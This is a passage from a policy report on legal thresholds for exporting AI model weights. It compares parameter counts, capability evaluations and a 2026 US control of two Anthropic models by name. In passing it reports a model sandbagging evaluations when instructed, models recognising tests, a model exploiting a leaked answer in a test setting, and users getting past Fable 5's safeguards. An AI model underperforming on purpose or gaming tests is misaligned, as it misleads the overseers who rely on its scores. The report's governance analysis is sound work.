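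If the law limits the parameter count itself, the choice between total and active parameters is harder. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts for each token, but the rest still hold knowledge it uses for other tokens. It is therefore usually better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, and worse than a dense model with the same total. Engineers sometimes multiply the two counts and take the square root, which gives about 234 billion for Large 4, but this rule of thumb would be hard to defend in a licensing dispute.

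The two counts can also rank models in opposite orders. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so both its counts are 405 billion. Kimi K2 is therefore larger by total parameters but smaller by active ones. It also scores better on most published tests, so the total is the better guide to capability in this case, although Moonshot had an extra year of progress in training methods to draw on.

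Biden's order did not specify whether it meant total or active parameters. Mistral's Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*), so it reaches the order's "tens of billions" by total count but not by active count.

The active count is also open to interpretation. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives 41 billion active parameters for Large 4's predecessor, including about 2.5 billion in the component that processes images. A rule would have to state whether such components count, or two exporters could report different figures for the same file.

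### Ways to change the count

A developer can also reduce the count after training. Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least to its results, and developers usually do some retraining afterward to recover lost performance. Nvidia researchers pruned Llama 3.1 70B to 51 billion parameters and reported that it kept 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. They retrained it on 45 billion tokens, which took about 6 × (5.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 0.2% of the original training compute. If the legal limit were 60 billion parameters, the developer of a 70-billion-parameter model could get under it with little additional compute.

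Mixture-of-experts models can be even easier to shrink. In October 2025, researchers at the chip company Cerebras reported that they had removed half the experts from Kimi K2 without retraining and with almost no loss on programming tasks. Removing them nearly halves the total parameter count but leaves the active count unchanged.

A developer could stay under a limit on active parameters by choosing a different architecture. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can pass each token through the same layers many times. With enough repetitions it does as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, and its scores on reasoning tests improve, but its parameter count stays at 3.5 billion.

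An exporter may not need to send a whole model. In a common form of fine-tuning, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, often less than 1% of the original number. If the original model is open-weight, the customer can download it and add the exported parameters to get the improved version. A rule would have to count the parameters of the assembled model, because counting only the exported ones would miss such transfers.

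Capability can also rise with no change in size. Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks after the Large 4 preview. *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks by typing computer commands, rose from 28% to 41%. Its total parameter count stayed at 1.05 trillion.

### Why file size is a poor substitute

File size would be an unreliable shortcut for officials because it depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter, as well as on the parameter count. At 16 bits each, Large 4's parameters would take up 2.1 terabytes. Lautier gives about 610 gigabytes for a 4-bit version, 302 to 378 for 2-bit versions and 233 for a 1-bit version, all with the same number of parameters.

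Even an official who knows the stated precision cannot reliably calculate the parameter count from file size. At exactly one bit per parameter, the 233-gigabyte file would hold about 1.9 trillion parameters, but it holds 1.05 trillion. Such files are larger than the stated precision implies because they usually store some parts of the model at higher precision, along with scaling factors for restoring the rounded numbers.

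Rounding can reduce capability. Mistral offers its Small 4 model at 8 and 4 bits, and the 4-bit version does worse on long texts, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*. Lautier found no public measurements of how much capability Large 4 loses at 1 or 2 bits. Lower precision also makes a model easier to run. The official 4-bit version of Large 4 needs four data-centre chips, while the 2-bit files fit in the memory of a 512-gigabyte desktop computer. A limit on parameter count would therefore restrict the data-centre and office versions equally. It would also exempt the small models that a group with little hardware can run most easily.

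### The count against the six criteria

| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter can measure it before export | Very good | The file lists its contents, even if another company trained the model |
| An official can check it | Good | Anyone with an unencrypted file can repeat the count, if the rule says which parameters to include |
| It tracks the danger | Poor | A model with 21 billion parameters can match one with 671 billion on science questions |
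| It is hard to design around | Poor | Developers can use more data, prune the model or reuse its layers |
| It leaves out what is available elsewhere | Poor | The number does not respond to new open-weight models, and some already have a trillion parameters |
| It stays valid between revisions | Poor | Small models can overtake much larger ones in under a year |

The parameter count does better than training compute on the first two criteria, but it tracks the danger less well and is easier to evade. A trillion-parameter limit would now mostly cover models of a size that anyone can download, while a much lower limit would cover many harmless models and still miss capable small ones.

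### Using the count alongside compute

The count is more useful as a check on a declared compute figure. Suppose an exporter declares 8 × 10^23 FLOP for a dense model with 70 billion parameters. An official can divide by 6N to find how many training tokens that implies:

D ≈ (8 × 10^23) / (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 1.9 × 10^12

That is 1.9 trillion tokens, but Meta trained its Llama 3 models of this size on about 15 trillion. The exporter may be telling the truth, since nothing forces a developer to use that much data, but the official has good reason to ask for the training records. For a mixture-of-experts model, she would use the active parameter count, which she can work out from the configuration file that normally comes with the weights. She could not detect an understated figure for reinforcement learning this way, because the formula covers only ordinary training.

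A parameter count could also serve as a floor, exempting small models from a compute rule. A dense model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations in ordinary training, about 46 times the highest token count in the Commission's list. An exporter that had adapted another developer's 8-billion-parameter model could therefore use the model file alone to show that the model was exempt, without needing the original developer's records.

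The floor would need an exception for biological models, because it would otherwise exempt the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, the DNA model in the previous section. It would also need one for small models trained on a large model's outputs, which could fall below the floor even if their inherited compute would have put them over the American limit. Officials would have to review the floor as small models improved. A floor of 30 billion parameters set in January 2025 would have exempted gpt-oss-20b seven months later.

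## Can a capability evaluation serve as a legal threshold?

Governments want to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm, which training compute and parameter counts measure only indirectly. In a capability evaluation, testers measure this more directly by giving the model dangerous tasks in a controlled setting and scoring the results. These evaluations are much less settled than the accuracy test for milling machines, but AI companies already base important decisions on them.

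### How companies judge their own models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines High and Critical levels for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

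These definitions contain no numbers. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests, but a model that exceeds them is not automatically High or Critical. An internal safety group weighs the scores with other evidence and advises the company's leadership. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, called the High cyber level vague and pointed out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated anything.

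In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. It confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Much of the evidence came from experiments that OpenAI describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a browser or an operating system, and common research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Working on the operating system, it took no more than 12 hours to find a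 way to gain extra privileges.

Irregular, a security firm that also tested Astra, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of the firm's test suites, but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

Both sets of results can be right, because the testers chose different targets and Irregular gave the model no internet access. But the Critical finding then depends on what counts as "hardened" and whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems. A company that leans towards caution can accept that ambiguity. If the same terms decided whether a firm could sell to a foreign customer, its lawyers would dispute what both words mean.

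Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the company's evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It later treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

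MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the next version, Mythos 5.1, and found that most of the case that it stayed below CB-2 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. The models had failed to supply good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Experts can recognise such failings, but it is hard to define a pass mark based on them.

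Companies also change their thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's older wording for CB-2 covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August.

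Capability thresholds already have some legal significance. OpenAI (2026) has published a document that links its safety practices to Californian and EU law, but developers still define the thresholds. OpenAI also considers a model's capabilities together with protections such as monitoring (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Most of those protections are not exported with the weights, so an export threshold has to be based on what the model can do without them.

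### A specimen entry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test that comes closer to a usable control parameter. In the test, called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a simulated company network and must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, in nine groups, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The steps include stealing passwords, moving between computers and reverse-engineering programs. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

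In April 2026 AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

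A control list entry based on this test might read as follows:

> Weights of an AI model that completes all 32 steps of the reference network range in 50% or more of runs, where:
>
> (a) the national testing institute holds the range and carries out the test;
>
> (b) the model works without human help, using the institute's standard software and up to 100 million tokens per run;
>
> (c) the institute makes ten runs, each from a fresh start;
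>
> (d) the institute first disables any safeguards that make the model refuse; and
>
> (e) the result applies only to the files tested and exact copies of them.

Condition (d) is there because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who did this to a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. OpenAI's framework has a similar rule for its own tests, which use a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model, as a buyer could. The specimen omits fine-tuning because there is no agreed standard for how much is enough.

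If AISI's runs met these conditions, the specimen would sort the four models like this:

| Model | Successful runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not controlled |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not controlled |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not controlled |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Controlled |

The entry leads to a definite answer each time, without information about how the developer trained the model. The two Mythos checkpoints also show why condition (e) is necessary. If the institute had cleared the first checkpoint and the result had covered later versions, Anthropic could have exported the second one freely.

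But condition (e) would be very hard to apply. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of one model does not carry over to versions that other people make from it, and public websites host millions of models, many of them such versions. No institute could run a 32-step attack ten times on each one. Exempting small modifications would make the work manageable, but a small modification can add a lot of capability, as DeepSeek's experiments with Alibaba's model showed.

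### What ten runs can show

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs may have a true success rate well above or below 30%. The true rate is the share of runs it would complete over a very long series. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. For 3 out of 10, that range is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate at the lower end would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of ten-run tests, and a model at the upper end would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of them.

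| Result | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Both intervals include 50%, so the test does not establish whether either checkpoint's true success rate is above or below the pass mark. The difference between the two checkpoints could be due to chance. If both had a true rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. There is separate evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. It completed a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint had never completed it.

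More runs would help. The next table shows how often the institute would classify a model as controlled if the pass mark stayed at 50%.

| True success rate | Controlled, with 10 runs | Controlled, with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% of the time | Almost never |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | Almost always |

With 100 runs, the institute would rarely misclassify a model whose true success rate was ten percentage points from the 50% pass mark. But at 100 million tokens per run, the test could take 10 billion tokens for each model, and it would still be little better than chance at classifying a model close to the mark. The designers of any entry have to accept some errors and choose which kind. To miss fewer dangerous models, they can lower the pass mark to, say, two successes in ten, but they would then control more models that would usually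 fail.

Exporters could also exploit chance. A model with a true success rate of 60% gets fewer than five successes in 17% of ten-run tests. If its developer submits three slightly different checkpoints, each with that rate, the chance that at least one avoids export control is 42%. The rule would need to limit repeat tests or pool the results of closely related models.

The institute could get more information from each run by counting completed steps, which would distinguish a model that nearly finishes from one that fails at the start. However, a pass mark of 22 steps is hard to justify in terms of danger, because an attacker who completes only 22 steps has not stolen the data.

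### How the method changes the score

Even a very long series of runs measures only how a model performs with a particular testing method. An important part of that method is the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its tools and memory. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used memory features designed by OpenAI. If the legal threshold had been 80%, the model would have been controlled only when tested with the second harness.

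The standard harness is better for comparing models, since it tests every developer's model the same way. An export official should care more about the higher figure, because a buyer can use whatever software works best. If someone writes a better harness next year, weights already exported will become more capable without anyone changing them.

How long a model is allowed to run matters in the same way. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrower cyber tests so that it can compare results over several years, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a token limit fixed in a control list entry would underestimate each generation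 of models by more than the last.

Testers also have to decide how to score the results. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it estimated this at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the results. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so almost any legal limit would fall between them, and the scoring method would determine whether the model exceeded it.

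Refusals cause a similar problem in biology. OpenAI tested Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a pass mark of 80% based on expert answers. Astra scored 63.33%, below the pass mark, but it refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. This method gives a cautious upper estimate, but it is still a guess. Testing a version that does not refuse would be better.

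The pass marks are based on fairly small groups of people. For another of OpenAI's biology tests, on errors in laboratory procedures, the company set the mark at 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts. With so few people, two or three strong or weak experts can move the mark considerably. For a newer test of protein prediction, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and said that setting a threshold was difficult.

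A detailed rule could make the results repeatable by specifying all these choices, but they would still be only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats its own results this way. Officials could allow for this by using the highest score from any recognised harness and setting the threshold some margin below the level they consider dangerous.

### Faulty and exhausted tests

Some tests contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models repair real software, has 500 problems. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, that dealt with errors in 42% of them.

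Several of OpenAI's tests for Astra had similar faults. In one, the model had to choose which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some earlier versions of Astra found the answer in the name of a computer setting, which included the words "single true". In another test, on security flaws in browser software, the public scoring program could not reliably identify which flaw a model had found, so OpenAI replaced it.

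Tests also lose value when models have seen the material during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Google's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI rebuilt the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39% on the new version. Differences in scoring may explain some of the drop, because the original test combines a model's best results from five attempts and gives credit for partial success.

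Other tests become too easy. When Epoch introduced FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, and Epoch declared the section saturated. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to recognise a High level in cybersecurity, also because models had become too good at them.

This kind of exhaustion is a serious problem for researchers trying to rank the best models, but less so for a legal threshold. If completing a network attack is dangerous, it remains dangerous when every new model can do it. The problem for a threshold is that open-weight models soon reach the same level. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested for cyber tasks, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. An entry that covered only the leading closed model in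 spring could cover a freely available model by autumn.

### Models that hold back, and tests that stay secret

An exporter who hopes to avoid a licence would want a low score, but most precautions against cheating are meant to prevent inflated scores, because developers usually want high ones. A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official test and let the buyer undo the change later.

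A model might also underperform without help from its developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection when instructed to. This does not show that Astra does so without being told to. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of its alignment results for Astra. OpenAI's framework suggests responding to deliberate underperformance by either finding a test method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. The second response would be difficult to defend in a licensing dispute, because the official would be refusing a licence based on a score that the model never achieved.

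Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend that auditors protect their criteria against gaming. But a control list works because exporters can classify their own products. If only the institute can run the test, every developer near the limit has to send its weights to a government laboratory, or give officials secure access to them, and wait for the result. By then, the developer may have changed the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that the conclusions lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

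The institute could reduce this burden by publishing a practice range of similar difficulty and keeping the official one secret. A developer whose model failed all 20 practice runs could be fairly sure that its true success rate was below about 17%, and could classify it as uncontrolled without waiting. Only models that did better would need the official test. Most exporters could then classify their own models, though a dishonest one could still deliberately spoil the practice runs it reported. Officials would therefore need the power to choose some models for a full test, as tax authorities choose returns for an audit.

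Who runs the test also matters. Toh and Jain compare assessment by developers, which is fast but has no independent check, with thresholds written into law, which are authoritative but slow and coarse. They favour certification by an independent body. AISI already does much of what such a body would need to do, but many countries that export technology have no equivalent. If each country used its own institute, exporters would have an incentive to seek the most lenient one.

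### The case for evaluations

Despite these problems, evaluation results are more directly connected to harm than compute or size. A model that can find its way through a company's network and steal its data is useful to an attacker, however its developer trained it. A threshold based on evaluations would also cover an efficient small model that falls below a compute limit, and would leave out a large one that proved less capable than expected.

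The connection between test results and real attacks is still incomplete. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Most of the newer biology tests are further removed from real attacks, since they measure general skills such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function.

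A test can also miss dangers that nobody thought to include. For this reason Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject evaluations as the main trigger for an international pause in training, but would use them to adjust a compute limit over time. The objection is strong when the pause is meant to prevent every kind of catastrophe, but weaker for a control list, which already has separate entries for separate dangers. Governments would still need several tests, because a cyber range would not measure a model's ability to design biological viruses, and a model that writes only DNA could not even attempt the exercise.

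Government institutes have made some progress towards common methods. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, timed human experts on more than a third of its narrower tasks, and applied its tests to both open-weight and closed models. In 2024 it published Inspect, free software that lets different testers run the same evaluation with the same settings. That November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested a Llama model and found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued draft guidance on how to run and report automated benchmark tests.

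This kind of work has to come before a standard, but it has not yet produced one comparable to the accuracy test for machine tools. AISI is now developing ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, so its original range will probably not be its main test for long. A control list would have to name a particular edition of the test, as it does for machine tools, and keep that edition in use long enough for exporters to rely on it. A government in a hurry can name particular models instead, as the United States did with two in June 2026. A government could also reduce testing costs by first using a cheaper measure to select which models to test.

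### Evaluations against the six criteria

| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter can measure it before export | Fair well below the limit, poor near it | Practice runs can clear weak models, but a secret test is in the institute's hands |
| An official can check it | Fair | An institute with the weights can repeat the test, but may need 100 long runs |
| It tracks the danger | Good for the skills tested | Passing means the model has done something harmful, though against an undefended target |
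| It is hard to design around | Fair | Making the model smaller or cheaper to train does not help, but training it to underperform might |
| It leaves out what is available elsewhere | Poor alone, but easy to correct | The pass mark does not move, but the institute can run the same test on open-weight models |
| It stays valid between revisions | Fair | Better training methods do not change what a pass means, but better harnesses can raise a model's score after export |

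## What happened when two models were controlled by name in June 2026?

The United States Commerce Department controlled two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by sending the company a letter that named them. Unlike the January 2025 control on model weights, this one took effect. It lasted 18 days and contained no measured limit.

### From release to shutdown in three days

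On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security. According to S&P Global (2026), the order required federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for new frontier models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic made it generally available. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

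On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and applied immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

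Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
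|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Selected partners only |
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national; off for all users | Licence needed for any foreign national; off for all users |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations; back for some American ones |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 1 July | Back worldwide, with an added safeguard | Still limited to approved American organisations |

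The last row shows that officials kept some influence over access to Mythos 5 after the legal control had ended. Foreign users no longer needed a licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over who else could have the model.

### Two names instead of a number

The control parameter was the models' names, and Lutnick stated no compute figure, parameter count or test score. The control was reportedly prompted by Amazon researchers' finding that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards to some of its cyber capability. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick himself said he feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

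Anthropic replied that the finding showed nothing special about Fable 5. It tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that they could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the behaviour in the Amazon report can't explain why officials controlled the two named models and not the many others.

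Officials may have had a better reason. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could be a sign of larger ones. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could distil it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

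These explanations call for different remedies. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it would do little against a group collecting ordinary answers for distillation. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about bypasses and computing capacity for joint testing. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the talks can tell which of these steps satisfied officials, or whether another developer would have to take all of them.

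### The legal grounds and the objections

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that previously didn't need one. The government used the same kind of letter for Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, such letters have usually concerned particular customers, and public restrictions often follow them.

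In an alert on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

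Many lawyers doubted that using a model remotely is an export. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives only answers and never sees the weights or source code. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access to controlled technology. According to WilmerHale, the bill had still not become law in November 2026. BIS's support for the bill is hard to reconcile with a claim that the authority already existed.

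Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The legal analogy is good, but distillation has worked well enough in practice that the worry about it is reasonable. The government's position was also stronger for Anthropic employees who handled the weights, because they did receive the technology.

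The other main objection was to the order's worldwide reach. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, so a Canadian programmer needed a licence because of a risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported capabilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Officials could answer that an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in almost any country, which is a practical argument for a worldwide rule but doesn't show that Section 744.22 permits one.

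Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the action before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said that BIS had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes such assessments, and that these letters do not have to go through the same review by other departments as licence applications. His reported answers did not address whether remote access is an export. They also leave it unclear what CAISI had found, since Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

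### The lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the directive set aside. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no existing entry on the control list covered access to a model in the cloud.

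The case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, ended without a ruling on those arguments. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims soon after Lutnick withdrew the controls. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June order.

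### How well does a name work?

Control by name is easy to apply. The exporter has nothing to measure, and officials and companies do not have to agree on how to count operations or run a test. Officials can also act quickly, and here they acted three days after the models' release.

Names identify models less exactly than they seem to, however. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two names for one underlying model, and Fable 5 returned under its old name with different safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to check their aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, because their software might call a controlled model under another label. If the June letter had still been in force when Anthropic finished Mythos 5.1, the company would have had to ask whether the new version was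 still the "Claude Mythos 5 Model".

The speed also depended on how Anthropic supplied the models. It could cut off every user on the day the letter arrived because the weights had stayed on computers it could control. If it had published the weights on 9 June, a letter on 12 June would have achieved very little. The government can therefore restrict remote access by naming a model after its release, but to restrict the weights it has to act before the first copy leaves the developer's computers.

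A letter to one American company does not restrict equivalent foreign models. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, around the time Fable 5 went offline. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which led a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5. Neither result proves that foreign users could replace what they had lost, because skill at coding differs from skill at attacking computers. But officials who control models by name have to keep checking for foreign equivalents themselves, and nothing obliges them to remove a name when an equivalent appears.

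Other American developers had to guess what the letter meant for them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June. According to National Law Review, OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over certain customers. It is unclear whether OpenAI also received a letter. National Law Review's table of government actions up to July lists no licence letter to another AI developer, but this is weak evidence that none was sent, because the letters are private. For example, the only public record of the H20 letter is a notice Nvidia filed for its investors.

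Hoefer warned that such decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody has written. Developers trying to follow that rule would know that two models had crossed a threshold, but not what the threshold was. Anthropic has started to draft a partial answer with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposed scale rates a safeguard bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would need and how easily other people could find the technique. With agreed pass marks, developers could use the scale to judge when a weakness in their safeguards might lead to a control. It would not help with exported weights, because the buyer can remove the safeguards.

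Control by name also makes it hard to check that the government treats similar companies alike. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The company was fighting the government in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This does not prove that the dispute influenced the June letter. If Lutnick had published a limit, outsiders could at least have checked which other models exceeded it.

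### The 0Y521 category

Mayer Brown suggested a more open method. BIS could identify the technical properties that concern it, then publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that need control but don't yet have their own entry. BIS created the category in 2012 for items that offer a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The Y is a placeholder for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. An entry normally lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or gives the item a permanent entry. In the meantime, the government can ask other countries to adopt the control.

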